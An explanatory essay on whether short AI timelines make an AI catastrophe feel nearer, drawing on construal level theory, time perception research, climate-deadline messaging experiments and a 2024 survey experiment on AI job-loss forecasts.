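# Do short timelines make AI catastrophe feel near?

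## What it means for a future catastrophe to feel near

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The most important level in these discussions is transformative AI, which changes society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. A timeline is short if it puts that change within a few years. Some people with short timelines also fear an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human control. The term does not cover job losses, however large.

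Some forecasters expect transformative AI within a few years, and many people agree in polls that AI could threaten humanity, yet few name AI when asked for their country's most important problem. Psychologists who study climate change have long held that people worry less about harms that seem far off in time. On that view, a danger forecast for four years from now should feel closer than one forecast for forty years from now. Either the short forecasts have not made the danger feel close, or people can feel that a danger is close without naming it as their country's most important problem.

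The forecasts differ by decades, and all of them are for when AI will reach some capability, not for when a catastrophe will happen. In July 2026, the list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is on the fast side. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI successor would be built with no human involvement. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. It put the median expert on the institute's panel at 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding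 forecasting record) at 2047, both assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the panel's AGI must outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### From a date to a priority

A short timeline can affect what people want from their governments only by way of several other things, which are easy to run together:

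1. *The date told*: the year in the article, speech or survey text that a person reads.
2. *The date believed*: the year the person would give as their own estimate.
3. *Felt nearness*: how close the event seems, whatever the calendar shows.
4. *Concern*: how worried the person says they are in reply to a direct question about the risk.
5. *Issue priority*: where the person places the issue when it must compete with others.

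Suppose a respondent named Denise, who drives a delivery van, reads in October 2026 that AI will transform the economy by 2030. She remembers similar headlines about driverless lorries, so the forecast doesn't change her own guess, which is still somewhere in the 2050s.

Suppose a woman believes transformative AI will arrive in 2030. Her last mortgage payment is also due that year, and it feels close because she has been counting the months. She never thinks about the AI date, so it feels more distant. She could also expect any catastrophe to come much later, or not at all, because a timeline predicts when the technology will arrive, not whether or when it will cause harm.

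A person who feels that an AI catastrophe is near may still not worry much, because she trusts engineers to cope or thinks it improbable. Even if she does worry and tells an interviewer so, she may name rents when asked for the most important problem facing the country.

People can also enter the chain halfway along. Denise might have feared intelligent machines since she saw a film at fourteen, with no date in mind. Researchers who record only what people read and how they later rank the issue can learn whether the whole chain held, but they cannot tell where it broke if it did, or attribute high concern to the date.

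### Psychological distance and construal level theory

The best-known account of felt nearness is Trope and Liberman's *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), which defines psychological distance as how far an event feels from oneself, here and now. This distance has four dimensions: time, space, social distance (whether the event happens to people like oneself or to strangers) and likelihood, which they call hypotheticality. A timeline bears most directly on the time dimension, or temporal distance.

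Time is only one of the four kinds of psychological distance, though. Someone who reads the date "2030" may still picture an AI catastrophe in a laboratory on another continent, among people she will never meet, and think it probably won't happen. Schubert (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, listed as an open question whether people think differently about the long-term future because of its great psychological distance.

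According to construal level theory, people also picture distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year before the wedding, a guest thinks about well-dressed people and the couple's love for each other; the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. The theory would predict that people think of an AI catastrophe in 2060 in general terms, such as "humanity loses control", but that when they imagine one in 2030, they ask which systems would fail and whether their children would still be at school.

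There is now serious doubt about whether time has this effect on thought. Calderon and colleagues ran the Construal Level International Multilab Replication (CLIMR), in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. To test the effect of time, they repeated an experiment that Liberman and Trope published in 1998. Participants imagine doing everyday things tomorrow or next year and choose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For example, "locking a door" can be "putting a key in the lock" (concrete) or "securing the house" (abstract). In the original experiment, which had 32 participants, the next-year group chose far more abstract descriptions, with the two groups' averages 0.92 standard deviations apart (d = 0.92).

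Calderon and colleagues tested 2,941 participants and found an effect of d = 0.08 for distance in time (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16), or about a third of one extra abstract answer out of 19. A two-group experiment would need nearly 5,000 people to detect an effect that small reliably, and the median sample in the earlier literature was 70. The effects for space (0.04) and likelihood (0.03) were indistinguishable from zero. The effect for social distance was the opposite of what was predicted (−0.27), but it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for abstract descriptions also sounding more flattering.

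*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, defends the theory. It criticizes the project for inattentive participants, participants answering in a non-native language, translations that lost the original meaning, and weak or confusing ways of suggesting distance. It also reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of time. Calderon and colleagues had already checked the time experiment without the roughly one-fifth of participants who failed a comprehension question. The estimate stayed at 0.08, though its interval then included zero. Effects were also no larger in laboratories where the suggestion of distance worked better. The criticism of the translations is harder to settle from the published analysis, although the researchers found no sign that results varied by language.

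Other projects have found similar problems. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, describes replications of 20 randomly selected studies from this literature, 19 of which failed despite samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* examines how harshly people judge wrongdoing, a question closer to catastrophe than locking doors. It reports four high-powered studies that found no systematic effect of temporal distance.

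These failures undermine the step from distance to abstraction. The evidence that later dates feel more distant is stronger. Calderon and colleagues asked participants from the other experiments how close or distant something feels if it takes place tomorrow, or next year, and the answers differed by d = 0.98. The commentary fairly objects that such checks did not test the actual manipulations, and it is unsurprising that next year feels further off than tomorrow. But the finding does concern whether an earlier date makes an event feel nearer, which must be true for short timelines to make catastrophe feel near.

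Nearness can also increase concern without changing how abstractly people think. *The Distinct Affective Consequences of Psychological Distance and Construal Level* reports experiments that separated the two effects. Distance made people's feelings less intense, while abstract thinking made their thoughts more positive. If that holds up, a near catastrophe could frighten people more than a far one even if they picture both in the same terms.

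### Why felt time is not calendar time

When a forecast falls from 36 years to two, the wait shrinks by 94%, but the event won't necessarily feel 94% closer. People notice proportional changes in heat, sound and light better than absolute ones, so one more candle makes a difference in a dark room but not in a bright one. Psychologists call this the Weber–Fechner law. *Looking ahead*, a study of how people value future rewards, considers the possibility that people perceive time in a similar, nearly logarithmic way.

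A simple curve with this property is

felt distance = ln(1 + a·t)

where ln is the natural logarithm, t is the number of years until the event, and a is a constant that sets how strongly the curve bends. The 1 ensures that an event happening now has a felt distance of zero. Take events 2, 6 and 36 years away, which is how far off 2026, 2030 and 2060 (the dates in one experiment on AI timelines) were in 2024. With a = 1, purely as an illustration, the felt distances are ln 3 = 1.10, ln 7 = 1.95 and ln 37 = 3.61. Moving the event from 36 years to two therefore cuts felt distance from 3.61 to 1.10, or by about 70%.

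The figure of 70% depends on the choice of a, as the other columns show.

| Years away | a = 0.1 | a = 1 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 1.95 | 4.11 |
| 36 | 1.53 | 3.61 | 5.89 |
| Fall in felt distance, 36 years to 2 | 88% | 70% | 48% |

On the same curve, a year matters much more when the event is already close. With a = 1, bringing a catastrophe forward from three years away to two shortens felt distance by 0.29, compared with 0.03 for bringing it forward from 36 years away to 35. Whether people expect transformative AI in 2028 or 2029 could therefore affect how they feel more than whether they expect it in 2059 or 2060.

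The evidence for curves of this kind comes from research on money and waiting. *Discounting Time and Time Discounting* (Zauberman, Kim and colleagues, 2009) reports that when people marked on a line how long various future periods seemed, logarithmic and power curves both fitted their answers better than a straight line did. But the line they marked had a fixed length, so they may have squeezed the longer periods together as they ran out of room. Kim and Zauberman (2009), in *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting*, removed this problem by using an on-screen bar that could grow without limit, scrolling once it passed the edge of the screen. They asked 66 students to set the bar's length to match 12 periods of between three and 36 months.

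The relationship was still curved. The best fit was felt duration = 1.05 × t^0.72, with t in months. Because the exponent is below 1, each added month adds less felt duration than the one before. On this curve, three years feels about six times as long as three months, although it is twelve times as long.

Kim and Zauberman then asked the same students how much they would want in return for waiting for a $75 gift certificate. The students seemed far more impatient over short waits than long ones when the Kim and Zauberman measured delay in calendar time. Their annual discount rate (the rate at which a reward loses value through delay) was 1.19 at three months and 0.41 at three years. When delay was measured by how long it felt to each student, the rate fell only from 0.75 to 0.53. Much of the students' apparent impatience therefore reflected how long the wait seemed to them.

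We can't tell from this how far away 2060 feels, because the longest period in the experiment was three years and the participants were undergraduates considering a gift certificate. If we nonetheless extend Kim and Zauberman's curve to 36 years, moving an event from 36 years away to two cuts its felt distance by about 88%, so their curve bends less over this range than the logarithmic one with a = 1. Most plausible curves give a large drop in felt distance. If people hear a date decades closer and believe it, but report no more worry, the nonlinear way they perceive time is unlikely to be the main reason.

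### Emotion, and the wording of a date

Strong feelings about an event can make it seem closer, an effect the curve leaves out because it treats felt distance as depending on time alone. *Feeling Close* (Van Boven, Kane and colleagues, 2010) reports six experiments in which emotional intensity reduced psychological distance. People who described an event emotionally felt it was closer than people who described the same kind of event neutrally. This held for embarrassing moments from their own past, past and future visits to the dentist, and a national tragedy. In the CU Connections interview *Five questions for Leaf Van Boven*, Van Boven gives the example of a midterm exam, which seems closer to a student when it arouses strong emotion.

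One explanation, proposed by Van Boven and Caruso (2015) in *The tripartite foundations of temporal psychological distance*, is that the experiences that usually accompany a change in real distance come to shape people's sense of distance. Events normally stir more feeling as they approach, so people can take strong feeling as a sign that an event is approaching.

Not every kind of arousal works this way. Kim and Zauberman describe an experiment in which heterosexual men rated photographs of either lingerie models or landscapes, then judged the length of future periods. The men who had seen the models judged all the periods to be longer than the other men did. The most likely explanation is that their arousal had nothing to do with any future event, whereas Van Boven and colleagues studied emotion about the event being judged, but this is a guess.

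Suppose a survey finds that people who feel an AI catastrophe is near are also the most worried. A short timeline may have made the catastrophe feel near, which then made them worry. Or a film or frightening news story may have worried them first, and the worry made the catastrophe feel near without changing when they expect it. A survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experiment can if it varies the date and keeps the rest of the text the same. A vivid story with a year attached would not isolate the effect of the date, because it changes the emotion too.

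People also treat "2030" and "in four years" differently, even when both refer to the same time. Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005), in *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, found that people discount a future outcome markedly less when they see a calendar date, such as October 17, than when they see the corresponding delay, such as six months.

Part of the reason seems to be that a date feels closer than the same period given as a number of days. In *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, Bröder and Krauß (2026) showed people pairs such as "21 days" and "January 29" and gave them six seconds to pick the shorter period. The 140 participants in the first study and 80 in the second tended to judge the date as shorter. Half the participants in the second study had to pick the longer period instead, and the effect persisted, so it was not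 just a habit of choosing dates. A period felt about 17% shorter as a date in the first study and about 7% shorter in the second. Bröder and Krauß trust the smaller figure more because the second study covered a wider range of differences.

Bröder and Krauß suggest that a stressful event may sound less threatening when its timing is given as a delay ("in four years") than as a date ("2030"). The difference is probably small, since seven per cent of four years is a little over three months, while the fast and slow forecasts are decades apart. Bröder and Krauß also tested no period longer than 284 days and avoided periods that crossed into a new year.

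### The finite pool of worry

The finite pool of worry is a hypothesis about the last link, from concern to priority. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more concern about one hazard leaves less for others. It grew out of work by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who argued in *Preferences for Separating or Combining Events* (1991) that people's resources for coping with emotional events are limited and take time to recover. Elke Weber, who studies judgement and risk, applied the idea to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006).

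If the hypothesis is right, people who come to feel that an AI catastrophe is near must worry less about something else, and most already worry about rents, wars and illness. But a low rank for AI in a poll is weak evidence for the hypothesis. When a pollster asks for the country's most important problem and allows one answer, that answer doesn't show how much the respondent worries about other problems. Denise could be very frightened of AI and still say "rents", without being near the limit of how much she can worry. To show that the pool of worry is finite, researchers would have to ask the same people directly about several hazards, more than once, and find that worry about the others falls as worry about AI rises.

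## Climate messages that brought the date forward

Campaigners and officials have long assumed that people put off worrying about climate change because the harm seems to lie in the future. *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), an article from the Australian university UNSW, describes this as a long-standing explanation of why people fail to act. The usual advice is to make the harm feel close, for example by writing about floods in the reader's own town, or about this decade instead of the end of the century.

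Climate researchers have tested this advice, and some of them did so by changing the date in a message.

### Closeness and concern in surveys

The environmental magazine Grist reported in 2023 that more than 1,300 works had cited *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, a survey study by Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon. For the study, the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,822 people in the UK face to face between January and March 2010, soon after what Ipsos' *Climate Change Still High on Publics' Agenda* (2010) calls "the winter controversies over climate science".

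*Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home* (University of Nottingham, 2012) reports that 41% of respondents thought Britain was already feeling the effects of climate change, while fewer than 15% thought the effects would never come or were more than a century away. Just over half (52.6%) agreed that climate change would affect their local area, and 44.6% that it would affect people like themselves. Respondents who felt closer to climate change tended to be more concerned about it.

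That correlation does not show that distance causes low concern. A man who thinks global warming is a hoax will say that it won't reach his town, won't come soon and doesn't worry him. All three answers come from his disbelief, and an earlier date would change none of them. This is a serious worry for the study by Spence and her colleagues because, according to *Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019), five of its ten questions about distance were about likelihood and only one was about time. When Wang and colleagues measured distance among Australian students, it correlated more strongly with scepticism about climate change (0.59) than with any other attitude or behaviour they compared it with.

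Concern could also be what makes climate change feel near, since Van Boven and colleagues found that strong emotion can make an event seem closer. Wang and colleagues suggest that reluctance to make sacrifices also affects perceived distance, by leading people to see the problem as further away.

The link between distance and action is not very stable. In 2014, Wang and colleagues surveyed 217 Australians and found that those who felt further from climate change were less willing to make personal sacrifices for the environment. When they repeated the survey with 216 people in 2016, distance no longer predicted that willingness once they accounted for scepticism and other differences between respondents.

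### The departure-date experiment

An experiment avoids these problems because it randomly assigns the date each person reads. *Here and now, there and then* (Rickard, Yang and Schuldt, 2016) is the closest climate counterpart to an experiment on AI timelines. It used "departure dates", which researchers at the University of Hawaii at Mānoa had published in *Nature* in 2013. A place's departure date is the year after which even an ordinary year there falls outside the historical range of its climate.

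Participants in New York state and Singapore read a mock news article about how life in either New York City or Singapore would change once the departure date arrived. The article gave the date as 2020, 2047 or 2066, chosen at random for each reader. The researchers then measured participants' support for climate policies, the risk they perceived to people's well-being, and how positive or negative they felt about climate change.

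When the study appeared, the three dates were about four, 31 and 50 years away, a spread similar to the one in the AI timeline experiment. On the logarithmic curve described earlier, with a = 1, moving an event from 50 years away to 31 reduces its felt distance by only 12%, while moving it to four reduces it by 59%. If felt nearness drives concern, the 2020 articles should have raised concern clearly more than the others.

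University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions* reports that American conservatives supported climate policy most after reading that New York would depart from its historical climate in 2066. The most effective message for conservatives therefore paired a nearby place with the most distant year, not an earlier one. American liberals' answers varied less with the message, and political outlook mattered less among Singaporeans. Singaporeans were more worried and more supportive of climate policy overall, but the dates did not cause this difference between the two groups.

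Janet Yang, one of the researchers, thought some dates might be "too close, too fear-inducing" (Gambini, 2016, *Changing the message could help communicate dangers of climate change*). Laura Rickard, who led the study, similarly suggested that 2020 could produce despair and helplessness. Both explanations assume that the early date felt close and that people recoiled from it.

Another possibility is that conservatives may not have believed the early date. In the Hawaii projections, 2020 was the date for tropical places such as Manokwari in Indonesia. A New Yorker who already doubted climate scientists could dismiss the claim that her own city had only a few years left, whereas nothing she saw around her would contradict a claim about 2066. If so, the early date didn't feel near to conservatives because they didn't believe it.

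It is also uncertain whether the pattern is real. *Here and now, there and then* describes the effects on conservatives' policy support as some of the largest in the experiment, but the finding concerns one political group in one country, and the best of six combinations of city and date, which could have come out on top by chance. Yang herself said the study needed replication. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment with roughly the opposite result, in which discussing the future consequences of climate change made Republican participants less likely to act.

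### Changing the date, or only how near it feels

In 2015, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of changing a drought's date, with 319 students in Perth. Most of the students watched an animated map of falling rainfall in the south-west of Western Australia. Every version used the same rainfall data, but the researchers relabelled the years so that severe drought arrived in 2014, 2050 or 2085. A control group saw no video.

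Although the dates were up to 71 years apart, students in the three groups felt about equally distant from climate change (p = 0.80). The researchers also gave each student ten one-dollar coins and let them donate some to a local nature charity. Students gave $6.03 on average, with no reliable difference between the dates. If anything, those shown a drought in 2014 tended to give less.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of the date, though. All the students who watched the video then read a message that began "Climate change is happening now", which may have cancelled out much of the difference between 2050 and 2085. Wang and colleagues point out that students in the 2014 group may have judged the drought less harmful because they were already living with it. Every student who saw a date also answered questions about either how or why rainfall was changing, which were meant to alter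 how abstractly they thought. The result is a reason to doubt that a new date easily changes how near climate change feels, but a simpler experiment might still find an effect.

Presenting the same date differently can also make it feel nearer. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Bashir and colleagues, published in 2014, in which participants marked the year 2020 on a line that started in 2010. For some, the line ended in 2025, so 2020 was two-thirds of the way along. For others, it ended in 2085, so 2020 was close to the start. The second group felt closer to 2020, and people who felt closer reported more environmentally friendly intentions and behaviour. The effects were small, and Wang and colleagues consider them unrepresentative of the wider literature.

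In the conference paper *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, Tetik and Faro (2025) told 800 people either that the Andean bear would face extinction or that it would have a healthy population. They gave the same time frame as either "by 2063" or "within 40 years". Participants then rated how long the remaining time felt, from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long).

| What would happen to the bears | "By 2063" | "Within 40 years" |
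|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Healthy population | 4.31 | 4.23 |

The wait for the threat felt shorter as a number of years than as a date. Bröder and Krauß had suggested that a stressful event might instead sound less threatening as a length of time, but their experiments used periods with no threat attached. Tetik and Faro found that the direction of the effect depends on whether people want the event to happen. When 201 people imagined a payment five months away, 58% of those who would receive the money said the wait felt longer as a number of months than as a date, while 62% of those who would have to pay said it felt shorter.

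The same 40 years felt much shorter when they ended in extinction. This gap between the table's rows averaged about 1.9 points, roughly four times the effect of the wording on the threat. Part of it may reflect how people understood the question, since 40 years is not long to save a species, but there is no need to hurry if the bears will be fine. Still, the gap suggests that the kind of event someone expects can affect felt time more than small changes in how a message presents the date.

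Tetik and Faro also measured real choices. A news app sent 23,035 users a notification that drought would displace 700 million people, either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". Of the users who saw "in 7 years", 2.5% opened the article, compared with 1.9% of those who saw "by 2030". In another study, with 295 participants, the share who chose a charity that protects Andean bears over one that protects sea turtles rose from 41% to 54% when the time of the bears' extinction was given as a number of years instead of a date. But someone who taps on a headline may only be curious, and a choice between two endangered animals is weak evidence of how worried a person is.

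### How 2030 became a deadline

The best-known short deadline in climate politics is "12 years". It came from *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, a report released in October 2018 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The report estimated that warming had reached about 1 °C above pre-industrial levels and would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate.

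That range, 2030 to 2052, was 12 to 34 years away in 2018. On 8 October 2018, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that the world had 12 years to limit climate catastrophe, using the lower end of the range. The middle of the range, 2041, was 23 years away.

The report also used 2030 as a policy milestone. Chestney and Chung (2018) reported that, to hold warming to 1.5 °C, the world would have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around the middle of the century. A country that misses the 2030 milestone will find the target harder to reach, but passing the date does not itself trigger any particular change in the climate. In the headlines, this milestone and the earliest date in a forecast became a single date for catastrophe.

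*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how a temperature limit became a deadline. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying what that meant. From the mid-1990s they increasingly took 2 °C of warming as the limit, and in 2015 the Paris Agreement added 1.5 °C as an alternative. Scientists discovered that peak warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, which let them convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit. Dividing that budget by current annual emissions gives a number of years, which several institutes now display on countdown clocks.

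Asayama and colleagues understand the appeal of a deadline. Running out of time is easier for most people to grasp than a gigatonne of carbon dioxide. They accept that the deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, and cite the youth climate movement as evidence. But they think setting a deadline is a mistake, for several reasons.

One problem with a climate deadline is that politicians can move it. They could let temperatures pass 1.5 °C and promise to bring them down later, or cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which would delay the deadline without cutting emissions. Asayama and colleagues draw here on research into scarcity, which finds that people short of time or money concentrate on the immediate problem, neglect others and borrow too much. A government that only wants to meet the deadline may also ignore whether its policies are fair, or use the language of emergency to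 justify authoritarian measures.

Asayama and colleagues also expect the deadline to damage trust. Climate change mostly does its harm gradually and intermittently, so people who expect a sudden catastrophe in 2030 may decide that scientists raised a false alarm. Asayama and colleagues also argue that the message appeals mainly to people who are already worried, while others find it alarmist. This last objection is the most relevant to short timelines, because it implies that a close date raises concern mainly among people who are already concerned. They do not test this argument on survey data.

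Defenders of deadlines can reply that a date helps people coordinate even if it frightens nobody. If every government chose its own year for cutting emissions, it would be hard to tell which were late, and each could wait for the others. A shared year lets voters, companies and courts compare promises with results. On this view, a climate deadline works like a tax deadline, which gets millions of people to file in the same month without anyone seeing it as a catastrophe.

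A deadline can coordinate people only while they believe that meeting it is possible and that missing it matters. In 2017, "Three years to safeguard our climate", an essay in *Nature* by seven prominent figures in climate policy, warned that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) noted that the three years had run out and asked what came next. More deadlines followed. Dialogue Earth reported that a later IPCC report called it "almost inevitable" that the world would exceed 1.5 °C, and said that emissions would have to peak before 2025 to limit warming to around 2 °C. Mike Hulme, one of the critics who wrote with Asayama, has since told Grist that the 1.5 °C goal was always impossible or very nearly so.

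Comparing polls from before and after October 2018 can't show whether the "12 years" deadline itself made the public more worried. In the months that followed, schoolchildren around the world went on strike, Extinction Rebellion activists engaged in civil disobedience, American politicians proposed a Green New Deal and the UK parliament declared a climate emergency. Any of these could have raised concern among people who had never heard of the deadline.

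Asayama and colleagues think that headlines about the deadline helped set off these events. If so, the date may have worked mainly through activists. A few thousand people took it seriously and marched, and millions saw the marches on the news. That would be a real effect of a short deadline, but it wouldn't show that climate change felt any nearer to the millions who watched. The marches could also have raised the issue's priority without raising concern. If a tenth of voters already worried about the climate and the marches convinced them to name it as the country's most important problem, its rank in polls would jump while the share of people who said they were worried stayed the same. To find the effect of the date itself, pollsters would have had to question the same people before and after the report, and ask whether they had heard of the 12-year deadline and believed it.

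### A danger that already feels present

Most people think climate change is already doing harm, so giving them an earlier date can do little to make it feel closer. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed opinion polls and found that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. Grist notes that 48% of respondents in a 1997 Gallup poll already thought global warming had begun. The review also covered 30 studies of whether making climate change feel closer leads people to act, and more than 80% of them found no evidence that it does. In a survey by Spence and her colleagues, more respondents expected effects in their own area than didn't, although people often cite the survey as proof that climate change feels remote.

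Some evidence points the other way. Tetik and Faro cite a large experiment in 63 countries, published in 2024, in which reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change more than any other approach tested. But that result is about belief, and it covers all four kinds of distance, not only time, so it doesn't show that an earlier date makes people worry more.

The failures of climate messages are therefore weaker evidence that short timelines would fail for AI. Australians can already see effects of climate change such as empty reservoirs, and the average student in Perth scored 2.2 on a distance scale from 1 to 5, which left little room to make it feel closer. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people who picture one as science fiction, centuries away if it ever comes, could in principle come to see it as much closer when they hear "2030".

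Readers also have more reason to reject a short AI timeline than the IPCC's dates. The IPCC stated its range of 2030 to 2052 with high confidence and on behalf of an entire field. A reader who doubts that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 can find experts who expect it decades later. If conservatives in the departure-date experiment dismissed 2020 because it seemed implausible, a much larger share of the public could dismiss a short AI timeline for the same reason.

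Another difference is that the IPCC forecast the warming itself, whereas an AI timeline forecasts when systems will reach some level of capability. Someone can accept a short timeline and expect better medical care by 2030. To become frightened, she also has to think that such a system would be dangerous. A person who hears that her city will run short of water can work out the harm for herself.

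## An experiment that told people AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, political scientists at the University of California, Merced, and Syracuse University, ran a survey of 2,440 American adults and showed most of them a forecast of when AI would threaten people's jobs. They randomly assigned each reader a forecast of 2026, 2030 or 2060. Climate researchers had already tried a similar experiment with departure dates.

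The harm in these forecasts was unemployment rather than an AI catastrophe, but the study still tests whether people worry more about a harm when they hear an earlier date for it. It also avoids a weakness of the climate experiments, which is that most people think climate change has already begun. In 2024, AI that could replace most workers was still in the future.

### What people read and what they answered

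Menon and Zhang's study appeared in *The Journal of Politics*, and its abstract is in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They split participants into a control group, which read no timeline, and three groups that read texts giving different dates for job loss from "transformative AI". Menon's university, UC Merced, describes the texts in a news article, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In each text, experts predicted that progress in machine learning and robotics could put people in many occupations out of work, including teachers, nurses, legal clerks and software engineers. So "transformative AI" in this study means AI that can do many people's jobs.

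Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and said whether they supported several policies, including limits on automation, money for retraining, more funding for AI research and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, they expected shorter timelines to make people demand retraining programmes or a basic income. That would require every step between hearing an earlier date and becoming more concerned to occur, and the concern would then have to lead people to support government action.

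The study measured some of these steps. Menon and Zhang controlled the date that people read and asked them directly about worry. Estimates of when jobs would be automated are a close but imperfect measure of the date people believed. A nurse could accept that AI will be able to do her work in 2026 and still expect her hospital to take 15 years to buy it. UC Merced's list of questions includes none about how near job loss felt or how people ranked the issue against others. Support for policies doesn't show priority, since a person can support retraining, limits on automation and a basic income without ranking any of them above cheaper rents.

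### What the dates changed

According to the UC Merced abstract, the main result was that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, and did not increase support for a basic income, limits on automation or retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a timeline, those readers were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of any of the policies.

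The control group read no forecast, while the other groups read that experts expect AI to replace nurses and software engineers, with a year attached. Any difference in worry in the pooled result could therefore come from the prediction itself rather than the year. Comparing the 2026 group with the 2060 group shows the effect of the year.

According to the news article, only the 2060 text, which gave the most distant date, significantly raised worry about job loss. But the article also states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract and with the article's own report that people who read of imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than people who read distant dates. The article is also unclear about when people expected job losses. It reports in one paragraph that shorter timelines did not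 meaningfully change those expectations, and in the next that people who had read about the rapid development of AI thought automation might come somewhat sooner.

Where the abstract and the news article disagree, the abstract deserves more trust, because Menon and Zhang wrote it to summarize their own statistics. "Slightly more anxious" may only mean that the 2026 and 2030 groups averaged somewhat more worry than the control group, by an amount that chance could explain. Neither source gives effect sizes, so this reading is a guess, but the size of the groups shows whether it is plausible.

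### What groups of 610 people can detect

If Menon and Zhang divided their participants equally, each group had about 610 people. Even if the texts had no effect at all, two groups of that size would differ a little in average worry, just by the luck of who landed in which. The typical size of this chance difference (the standard error) is

√(1/610 + 1/610) = 0.057 standard deviations.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 0.11 standard deviations. The true effect must be larger than that, (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.057 = 0.16 standard deviations, to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result, because random variation can make the observed difference smaller than the true one. For a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between 50% and 58% of people saying they are worried.

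The pooled comparison sets 1,830 people against 610, so it can pick up somewhat smaller effects.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it between two groups | Chance of detecting it with the three texts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 42% | 57% |
| 0.16 | 80% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 99% |

These figures assume equal groups and no statistical adjustment for age, education and so on, which would sharpen the estimates a little.

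Suppose, for illustration, that worry was higher than in the control group by 0.08 standard deviations after the 2026 text, 0.08 after the 2030 text and 0.16 after the 2060 text. Only the 2060 difference exceeds the threshold of 0.11. The average of the three, 0.107, exceeds the lower threshold of 0.09 for the pooled comparison. The shorter timelines would have made people "slightly more anxious", but not significantly so. These made-up numbers fit every reported result about worry, including those that seemed to conflict.

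In this example, the 2060 and 2026 groups differ by only 0.08, which chance could easily produce. So the reported results don't show that the distant date worried people more than the near one. ScienceBlog makes that claim, but the university's article supports only a narrower one, that the 2060 group differed significantly from the control group while the other two did not. The 2060 result could also be a fluke. If none of the texts had any effect, at least one of the three comparisons with the control group would still be significant a little more than one time in ten.

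The null result rules out large effects but is much less informative about small ones. If the 2026 text had raised worry by 0.3 standard deviations more than the 2060 text, Menon and Zhang would almost certainly have detected the difference. An observed difference just short of significance would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.22 standard deviations, so an insignificant result could still be consistent with a moderate effect.

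In the replication project on construal level theory, people's ratings of how distant an event felt differed by 0.98 standard deviations between tomorrow and next year. If moving job loss from 2060 to 2026 had a similar effect on felt distance, and a sixth of that effect carried over into worry, worry would have differed by about 0.16 standard deviations, which the study had a good chance of detecting. So either the date barely changed how near job loss felt, or felt nearness barely affects worry. But if time affects worry as weakly as it affected abstract thinking in that project (0.08 standard deviations), the study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

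### Whether people believed 2026

According to UC Merced, Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This is sensible, since the start of 2026 was only 21 months away in March 2024. A teacher who read that AI might replace her by then could look around the staff room and see no sign of it. American conservatives in the climate departure-date experiment also responded best to the most distant year, and disbelief may explain that too.

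The doubters had a point. In late December 2025, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues wrote in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* that AI had not yet displaced workers on a large scale.

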